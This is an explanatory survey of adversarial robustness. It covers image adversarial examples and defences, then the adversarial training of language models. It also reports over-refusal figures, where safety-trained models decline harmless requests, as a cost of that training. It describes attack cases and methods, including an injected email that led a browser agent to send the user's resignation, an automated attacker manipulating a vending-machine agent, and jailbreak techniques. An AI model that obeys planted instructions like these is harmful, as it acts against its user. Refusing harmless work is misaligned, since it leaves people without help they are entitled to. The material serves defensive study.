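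For example, a linear classifier might compute the score x₁ − 2x₂ and assign the positive class when the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.1) belongs to the positive class and scores +0.3. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.15, the worst change lowers x₁, which has a positive weight, and raises x₂, which has a negative one. The resulting input, (0.35, 0.25), scores −0.15, which changes the predicted class to negative. The score drops by 0.15 × (1 + 2) = 0.45.

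The next step is to train on the altered input, with the loss ln(1 + e^(−score)) and a step size of 1. One update moves the weights from (1, −2) to about (1.19, −1.87) and raises the worst-case score to −0.05. A second update moves them to (1.37, −1.74) and raises the worst-case score to +0.04, so no permitted change to this input can now flip its classification. Training on the original input would mostly have raised the first weight, but training on the altered input also moves toward zero the second weight, which the attacker gains most from.

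Making a classifier more robust can reduce its accuracy, even in this small example. Suppose (0.5, 0.3) belongs to the negative class. The original classifier correctly scored it −0.1, but the updated one scores it +0.16. Training on both inputs cannot fully solve the problem. They differ by only 0.2 in x₂ and each may move by 0.15, so their permitted regions overlap. A classifier that gets every version of one right must therefore misclassify some versions of the other.

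### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues makes the whole change at once:

x + ε × sign(slope of the loss with respect to x)

Here ε is the most that any coordinate may change. For a linear classifier, the attack finds the exact worst case. With n inputs and weights of average size m, it changes the score by εmn, so changes too faint to see in any one pixel add up over thousands of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this. The altered input usually lay in a different linear region of the network from the original, and the network was less linear in the attack's direction than in random directions. The attack works well, but near-linearity is at best an incomplete explanation of why.

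Training on adversarial examples cut a network's error rate on altered images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or higher, so the benefit comes from searching for alterations that cause errors.

Because a network's slope changes from place to place, a single large step can miss the worst input. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps instead:

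x_next = Π(x_now + α × sign(slope of the loss at x_now))

The step size is α, and Π moves any coordinate that has left the permitted range back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues started from a random permitted point and took seven steps of 2 brightness levels, within a limit of 8 levels out of 255. To check the search, they ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images. The final losses were all similar, which suggests that much worse changes are rare or hard to find by following gradients, though it doesn't rule them out.

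The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against the seven-step attack and 45.8% against the twenty-step attack. The same network can therefore appear about ten percentage points more robust if the tester uses the weakest of these attacks instead of the strongest.

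One-step training takes less computation than many-step training but can collapse, which means that the network learns to recognise the narrow set of changes the one-step attack produces and has no resistance to anything else. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network that kept 80% accuracy on unaltered images while its accuracy under a strong attack was zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong one-step setup that collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 succeeded, and their accuracy under one strong attack came within 0.1 percentage points of that of many-step training. One-step training is therefore usable, provided that the developer tests with many-step attacks throughout training.

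### What the designer has to choose

Designers usually limit either the change to each colour value (an ℓ∞ limit) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (an ℓ2 limit). Both are easy to compute, and small limits nearly always preserve the label. A larger limit protects against more attacks but reduces accuracy more, and a limit can be too large to make sense. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey. Some developers of language models perturb internal activations instead of the input.

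More search steps give a closer approximation to the worst case, but each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the usual ten-step search makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. Network size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks put every image in the same class.

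Robust classifiers also need far more data than ordinary ones, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Developers therefore add synthetic images, usually from diffusion models. Bartoldson and colleagues mixed seven synthetic images with each real one in their best runs, but a network trained on synthetic images alone did nearly as well. Poor synthetic images limit how much a larger dataset can help.

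The last choice is how much weight to give unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images, while Goodfellow and colleagues weighted altered and unaltered images equally. Bartoldson and colleagues used a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to β times a measure of how far the network's prediction moves under attack. They set β to 5. A higher β favours consistency under attack over accuracy on unaltered images. The right setting depends on how often the classifier will face an attacker, which the developer cannot learn from a benchmark.

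### How far current classifiers have got

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of classifiers tested with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under all four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's classifiers with ordinary ones.

| Images and permitted change | Most robust entry, unaltered images | Most robust entry, under attack | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
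|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per colour value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Part of the gap on unaltered images comes from differences in network design. Robust networks score between 3.5 and 17.5 points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, depending on the test. Bunzel also notes that the leaderboard's newest entry dated from 2024, so it may not include the best recent work.

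Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether scale would close the remaining gap. They trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted the loss to a formula which, for perfect synthetic data, is

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers used the formula to help train a network that reached 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, three points above the previous record. But the formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

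To find out why accuracy should have a ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the network.

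With the invalid images removed, the network scores 79.5% and people score about 96.5%, so invalid images do not account for the remaining 17-point gap. The human figure is a rough estimate based on three colleagues. The attacks also targeted the network rather than the viewers, and an attack designed to fool people might lower their score too.

Later work has not found an easy way to close the gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success falls only with the logarithm of model size, so each further reduction requires multiplying the size again. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to let models reason for longer before answering questions about images. They found that it helped mainly when the model already had adversarial training. A model that misperceives the picture can reason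 at length about the wrong thing. In one case, the ordinary model wrote that a weevil's snout was absent, while the adversarially trained one mentioned the snout 28 times.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

A classifier can pass a gradient-based test and still be as easy to fool as before. Suppose the linear classifier above first rounds each coordinate to the nearest 0.05. Tiny changes to the input then leave the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack stays where it started. The classifier therefore appears perfectly robust, but (0.35, 0.25) still fools it, with a score of −0.15.

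Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in seven of nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Some defences used operations with no useful slope, like the rounding here. Others added randomness, which made the slope at any moment misleading, or passed the input through so many stages that the slope vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues found a way around each type. For rounding, they calculated the score with the rounding in place but the slope as if it were absent. For randomness, they averaged the slope over many draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues withstood their attacks with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is a large part of why later researchers built on it.

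They also listed signs that a test is failing because of a hidden gradient.

| What the tester sees | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks succeed more often than many-step ones | More steps should find changes at least as damaging |
| Attackers without access to the network do better than those with it | Access should only help |
| Attacks with no limit on the change sometimes fail | The attacker could replace the whole picture |
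| Random changes succeed where the gradient search fails | Following the slope should beat guessing |
| A larger limit does not raise the success rate | Every smaller change is still available |

These signs are useful but do not replace an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Hardly any researchers used adaptive attacks in 2017, and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, weakened all thirteen published defences they examined. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Their successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. They also found that several defences made adversarial training less effective when combined with it, because the attack used in training could no longer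 find the damaging inputs.

They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. By contrast, RobustBench argues that a fixed test is mostly accurate if the leaderboard restricts which kinds of model may enter, though it also accepts adaptive tests. Fixed tests have exposed many overestimates of robustness. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports a network with 51.3% accuracy against a fifty-step attack but 42.4% against AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. Adaptive attacks may still become automatic. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well language models can break published defences on their own.

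All four of the current leaders in the table use a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. This could plausibly hide gradients, so the leaders deserve the same scrutiny. *MeanSparse* tests for the problem with an adaptive attack on a small network. The attack did more damage than the standard one, but most of the technique's benefit seems to have remained. That is reassuring, though a test by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

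### Robust to the wrong change

A classifier can also be truly robust to the changes it trained on but fragile to others. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's two tests each allow changes that the other forbids. The first lets every colour value move by up to 8/255, which can produce a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74. The second limits the Euclidean length to 0.5 but lets an attacker move a single colour value by half its range, about 16 times as far as the first test permits.

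Athalye and colleagues noted that training against changes under one kind of limit gives only partial protection against changes under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a larger comparison of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging kind each time, accuracy fell below random guessing. Protection also depends on the size of the changes. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues resisted changes up to the size used in training but failed abruptly on slightly larger ones.

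A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its label when the picture has changed so much that a person no longer sees the object. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether training on small changes helps with this. Such training may well not help, since it rewards a network for keeping its answer when the picture changes.

### Proving a bound

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no permitted change can succeed. In the original linear classifier, the input scores 0.3 and the absolute values of the weights add up to 3, so no change of less than 0.3/3 = 0.1 per coordinate can flip the label. For a neural network, a designer can restrict every layer to limit how fast the network's output can change with its input, then use the gap between the top two classes' scores to calculate a similar bound.

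Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winner gets a share p of the votes, no change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a 90% vote gives a radius of 0.32 and a 99% vote gives 0.58. The developer has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and each picture may need thousands of passes through the network.

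Requiring a proof also lowers accuracy. *LipShiFT* (2025) compares certifiable CIFAR-10 classifiers at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Their accuracy on unaltered images ranged from about 72% to 87%. The best of them classified 82.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack, and the share it provably classifies correctly cannot be higher than that. The leading adversarially trained classifier scores 95.5% on unaltered images and 87.3% under attack at a radius more than three times as large, but a better attack could lower the second figure. No future attack can lower a proven figure, which is why some safety researchers look to proof for worst-case guarantees. However, a proof guarantees only that altering an image within the radius won't change the classifier's answer, which may still be wrong.

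### A small version of the alignment problem?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call image robustness a "warmup problem" for alignment. A robust classifier would share a human concept, such as "cat", across every possible picture, and alignment requires the same for much harder concepts. They measured the set of images that a network confidently places in one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary along roughly 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every picture, which would explain why a small change to a picture is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, but even the most robust networks' sets were far from matching human concepts.

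Attacks on robust networks also tend to alter images in ways that people can understand. McDonald and colleagues tried to make models describe a football as a cube. Faint noise was enough to fool the ordinary model, but the attack had to redraw the ball with corners to fool the most robust one.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), however, offer evidence in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that robust classifiers do not necessarily categorize pictures as people do. They used a GAN to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, but their average had to be 50% because people's choice on each picture always matched one of the two classifiers. A fairer comparison uses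 17 robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust training evidently fails to teach classifiers a good deal of how people categorize pictures.

The warm-up argument is therefore a better reason to worry about failures on image classifiers than to work on classifiers first. The designer of an image classifier has the correct label for every training picture and an exact description of what the attacker may do. Someone training a language model to behave well has neither. Persistent failure on image classifiers is thus a bad sign for language models, but success would leave most of the harder problem unsolved.

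Image robustness has become a practical problem, whatever it says about alignment. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used projected gradient descent on freely available image models to make pictures that also fooled commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or evade a content filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues stress that the models remained honest and followed their rules throughout. The models answered truthfully about what they perceived, but this differed from what a person would see. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this kind of error.

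## Training a language model against an automated attacker

People attack language models mainly in two ways. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material the model reads, to divert it from its user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an injection that the company's automated attacker found while testing a browser agent, a language model that can read web pages, click and type. The attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive the user's resignation instead.

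In red-teaming, people or models search for inputs that make a system misbehave. It becomes adversarial training when the developer trains the model on those inputs.

### What changes when the input is text

An attack on text has to swap whole tokens, because it cannot change a word slightly the way it can change a pixel. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. The gradient only roughly indicates which token to swap, so the attack has to try many candidates, which is slow inside a training loop.

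Text also has no obvious counterpart to the limit on pixel changes. An attacker can completely reword a harmful request, translate it or spread it over several messages without changing its meaning. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the aim by the model's output, which should not be harmful whatever the prompt.

Another model usually judges whether replies are harmful. It might score each reply from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.5 as a failure. If it scores invented, useless instructions as dangerous, training rewards the attacker for eliciting them.

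A model can defeat every attacker by refusing every request, so its attack success rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest, a common test of this, has 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, for example by using the word "kill" about a computer program.

### One round of training

Developers differ in the details, but a round usually goes like this:

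1. Define the scenarios. For each one, specify the model's task, what the attacker controls (perhaps one email or the text of a web page) and which outcomes count as a failure.
2. Have the attacker write attacks, observe the model's responses and revise.
3. Judge the results, including whether the model completed its original task.
4. Train the model on the attacks that succeeded, mixed with ordinary tasks and with harmless requests that look suspicious.
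5. Test the updated model on new scenarios, and on attackers that supplied none of the training data.

Failure is hard to define. Anthropic notes that jailbreaks range from minor lapses to ones that let users get many kinds of dangerous help, and that developers and governments have no agreed scale for their severity. If all jailbreaks count equally in training, most of the training will go toward whichever kind is easiest to produce.

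A developer's own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers in the second step. OpenAI's attacker for the browser agent could send a draft attack to a simulator, get back a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before committing to it. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders. OpenAI then trained the agent, giving priority to attacks that still worked against the current version.

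The final test needs data that nobody has used for tuning. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026), the agent GPT-6.1 Sol spent 12 hours retraining a small model that had lost its safety training. The agent could test its attempts on 338 questions any number of times, but the experimenters held back another 337 until it had chosen a final version.

### A fixed set of attacks or a co-trained attacker

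The simplest method is to collect attacks once and train on them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with Self-RedTeam, a method in which the attacker and defender learn at the same time. One language model plays both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. As the defender, it replies to the rewritten requests. It can reason privately before writing in either role.

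A judge model labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender's main reward has one term for harm and one for appropriate refusal. If each term has size 1, the totals are as follows.

| Request | Reply | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply that is not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
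| Harmful | Harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

When half the requests are harmful, a defender that refuses everything earns an average reward of 1, while one that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones averages 2. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward, plus a reward for preserving the intent of its original request. Even so, when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, it preserved the intent only about half the time, apparently because it could win more by changing it.

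They also offer a proof that self-play leads to safety. In a simplified game, the defender scores zero for a refusal and less than zero for a harmful reply. If some prompt still drew harmful replies at equilibrium, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so the two sides would not have been at equilibrium. The argument is correct, but a defender that refuses every prompt would also satisfy the theorem. In addition, "harmful" means harmful according to the judge, and nothing ensures that training reaches an equilibrium.

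The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The table gives results on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The two main methods also trained the model on ordinary conversations.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | IFEval prompts followed |
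|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 99.2% | 73.8% |
| Meta's official version | 67.5% | 98.4% | 77.8% |
| Fixed attacks | 43.2% | 89.4% | 58.4% |
| Self-play | 24.0% | 80.6% | 59.2% |
| Self-play without private reasoning or ordinary conversations | 6.2% | 47.0% | 47.9% |

Training with self-play cut the success rate of attacks by nearly half compared with training on fixed attacks, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests, so part of the gain may come from general caution. The model in the last row is the safest and the least useful. Liu and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minimal, which fits the knowledge tests but not the drop of almost 15 points on IFEval. The training requests also came from WildJailbreak. On an unrelated set of jailbreaks, the advantage of self-play was smaller, with 39.6% of attacks succeeding compared with 45.2% after training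 on fixed attacks.

The clearest benefit of self-play was more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a frozen defender settled on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, regardless of the request it started from. This resembles mode collapse in a generator. Attacks from self-play were 21.8% more diverse, measured by similarity in meaning, because an attack stops working once the defender learns to resist it.

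*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also widens the search from single strings to categories of query, described in plain language, that lead a model to break its rules. Real users are more likely to send a query from one of these categories than to type an optimised string.

### Changing activations instead of words

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. These numbers can change by small amounts, so the gradient methods used on images work on them directly. Continuous adversarial training searches for a change δ to the embeddings that makes a harmful answer more likely, then updates the model to lower

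ln p(harmful answer | prompt + δ) − ln p(refusal | prompt + δ)

Latent adversarial training alters the model's internal activations at a later layer in the same way. Both methods are far faster than searching through text. The altered numbers need not correspond to any words, so some of the training targets failures that no prompt could trigger.

The search can also be narrow. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier latent methods find one change per step, usually by aiming at one fixed harmful answer, and so keep producing the same kind of misbehaviour. Its method learns several changes together and records the size and direction of the shift each one causes in the activations of a deeper layer. It then maximises the nuclear norm of these shifts, which grows with their size and with how much they differ. Two shifts of length 1 in the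 same direction have a nuclear norm of √2, or about 1.41, while two at right angles have a norm of 2. Chen and colleagues found that the model's harmful replies became more varied in meaning and that training on them improved its resistance to jailbreaks.

Models trained on altered embeddings resist optimised strings but can still fail when someone translates a request or changes its tense. Hu and colleagues attribute this weakness to a shortage of training prompts, although the training finds the worst change near each one. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training, uses a diffusion language model to generate more prompts. Such a model can fill in any missing part of a text, so it can propose prompts that fit a given answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 most effective and applied continuous adversarial training to these. A further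 penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary conversations.

They tested two models on 100 other behaviours with five kinds of attack, and counted a behaviour as broken if any attack succeeded. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters failed on 36% and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion on 18%, compared with 77% and 75% for the next-best method. Both parts of the method were necessary. On Llama, using only the altered embeddings or only the new prompts left 88% of behaviours broken, though different attacks succeeded in each case. The method again increased over-refusal. Llama's rate of answering XSTest's safe prompts fell from 66% to 46%, and Qwen's from 75% to 46%.

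One of the five test attacks used the same diffusion method that had produced the training prompts. This attack also did the most damage to the competing methods, so the comparison somewhat favours Distributional Adversarial Training.

### Learning to turn back

Training on a fixed refusal mostly affects how a reply begins. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) tested how models continue a reply when given the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues' Qwen model almost always refused when it wrote the whole reply itself, but it never refused directly after being given eight such tokens. It usually stopped or repeated itself, and occasionally it complied.

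Their own method trains on replies that the model itself writes under attack. The model receives the disguised request and answers it. A frozen copy receives the plain request, which it would refuse, and gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in the first model's answer. Training then moves the attacked model towards the copy. Suppose that, midway through a harmful answer, the attacked model gives 80% to continuing and 20% to turning back, while the copy gives 10% and 90%. The divergence at this point is

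0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36 nats

If K is the total expected divergence between the attacked model and its copy over the rest of the reply, their chances of eventually refusing differ by at most √(K/2). If the copy would refuse 95% of the time and K is 0.02, the attacked model will refuse at least 85% of the time. If K is 1.36, the gap could be as large as 82 points, so the guarantee is nearly useless. The actual training loss only approximates K, and matching the copy won't teach the attacked model to turn back and refuse if the copy doesn't do so.

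Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran all the models below through the same tests.

| Model and training | Behaviours broken by at least one attack | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, original | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Distributional Adversarial Training | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Adversarial Self-Distillation | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5, one after the other | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3, original | 100% | 80.0% |
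| Llama 3, Distributional Adversarial Training | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3, Adversarial Self-Distillation | 8% | 44.0% |

On Llama, the new training leads to far fewer successful attacks and no extra refusals. On Qwen, the model with the new training fails to give a proper answer to more than two-thirds of harmless prompts. For instance, it called stopping a Python program inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing so. Its score on a standard test of knowledge fell by less than one point, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem. The training does include harmless prompts. After one round on Llama, the model answered 75.6% of safe prompts when harmless prompts were part of the training and none when they were left out.

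The table also shows how much a robustness figure depends on who measures it. The figure for Distributional Adversarial Training rose from 18% to 44% on Qwen and from 36% to 47% on Llama. Most of the increase came from an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Hu and colleagues found that this attack never succeeded against their Qwen model, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues, using their own implementation and budget, succeeded on 35% of behaviours. No other group has yet retested the models that Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained, and they trained those models on the same kinds of attack that appear in the test.

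### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the largest published effort, in which an attacker was trained with about as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training runs. The attacker, GPT-Red, learned by reinforcement learning against a varied set of defender models that were also learning. It was rewarded for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they could not succeed by refusing to act. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool.

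OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios that differed from those in its training. Both attacked GPT-5.1 with indirect injections, which reach a model through material it reads. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. The announcement doesn't give the time or number of attempts each side had, and a program can try far more variations than a person.

A more realistic test involved a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to those responsible for the machine. The test shows that attacks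 developed in simulation can work on a live system even when the attacker has no information about which model the system uses.

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had generated attacks for training each model since GPT-5.3. One of those versions discovered a type of attack that gives the model a false record of its own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injection attempts.

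The 84% and 0.05% figures measure different things, so they can't be read as before and after. The first is the share of scenarios in which at least one indirect injection worked, and the second is the share of single direct injection attempts that succeeded. A rate of 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of getting through at least once.

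The more important limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol was tested by GPT-Red, whose attacks it had trained on. OpenAI used new scenarios for the test, so memorisation alone does not explain the result, but the model could have learned patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red had finished training by then and could not adapt to GPT-5.6 Sol. A version retrained against GPT-5.6 Sol, or a person with different ideas, might do considerably better. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures than the company's best model of four months earlier on its hardest set of direct injections. This claim is more modest and probably a better guide to the improvement.

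OpenAI recognises that a model can appear safer by refusing more or doing less. It tested general abilities and designed tasks to detect over-refusal. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected but gives no figures. Those figures would be useful because the smaller academic models lost so much compliance. If GPT-5.6 avoided this problem, a plausible reason is that the defenders were rewarded for finishing their tasks.

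OpenAI has not released GPT-Red. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, describes this as a refusal to release something that works too well. OpenAI says that using a separate attacker keeps the malicious skills it trained into GPT-Red away from people who would misuse them. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, the model that a developer would deploy is also the trained attacker. Liu and colleagues consider the risk minimal because the model defends itself so well, but this is not very reassuring when 24% of attacks on one test still succeeded. Because GPT-Red remains internal, outsiders cannot use it to check OpenAI's results or to test other companies' models.

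### Anvil and outside testers

Anthropic also trains its Claude models against simulated attacks. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, the company shows Claude web pages containing injections and rewards it for recognising and refusing them. Anthropic instead uses its most capable published attacker, Anvil, to test and improve the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes Anvil as many separate Claude sessions that attack in parallel and adjust to each response.

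In a biology test with eight questions and three generations of classifier, Anvil found a more serious jailbreak than human testers did in 23 of the 24 combinations and an equally serious one in the other. Anvil took one or two days, while the human testers had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. In another test, Anvil needed 435 requests to make a model reveal a substantial part of its hidden reasoning, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

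People still contributed attack strategies that Anvil did not use. Claude sorted samples of both sides' biology attacks into 54 strategies, of which 30 were used by both, 6 only by Anvil and 18 only by people. The strategies that only Anvil used scored higher on average, but a classifier tuned only on Anvil's attacks would have had no training on a third of the known strategies.

The results of Anvil's cybersecurity tests depend heavily on the definition of failure. Outside experts attempted 22 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic found that in 9 of these, the experts had used a less protected model to write or run part of the attack, so it counted only the two in which the protected model did everything. Under the same rule, Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations. The strict definition is useful for measuring one model's safeguards, but it understates what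 a determined group could achieve, because real criminals could also use less protected models.

The strength of the attacker matters just as much. With a similar budget, Anthropic's previous automated attacker succeeded on 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil succeeded on 118. The safeguards would have looked much better to a team that had only the older tool. Anvil depends on a Claude model without safeguards. When Anthropic turned on the attacking model's safeguards, they stopped 97% of the sessions, which suggests that outsiders could not easily build an equivalent from the public version.

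Outside tests have had similar results. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models confirmed each success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises for harmful requests had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government testers found weaknesses in the company's classifiers before and after release.

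Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against adaptive attackers. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of experiments in which such attackers got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time. Model developers largely accept this. OpenAI wrote of its browser agent that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. It keeps retraining the model as its automated attacker finds new weaknesses, and adds monitoring and requests for confirmation around it. If a model resists 95% of attacks and a separate filter stops 95% of the rest, only 0.25% get through, although an attacker who can observe both will look for attacks that pass both.

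Filters can also over-refuse. The first version of the system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a jailbreak that worked on everything, but it refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38% and was similarly robust in tests on synthetic attacks.

### Counting the attacker's work

If a patient attacker will eventually succeed, it makes sense to measure how much work that takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow this idea from computer security and measure the work in arithmetic operations. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion for 250 tokens. They add up the operations over all the steps of an attack, including those of any model that helps write it, and report the average number used per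 request by the time half the requests have succeeded. A success rate after ten attempts would not distinguish a model that complies on the first attempt from one that complies only on the tenth.

The table gives this cost in trillions of operations. "Not reached" means that fewer than half the requests had succeeded after ten steps.

| Model | Gradient-guided search | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
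|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before instruction training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| After training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| After training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
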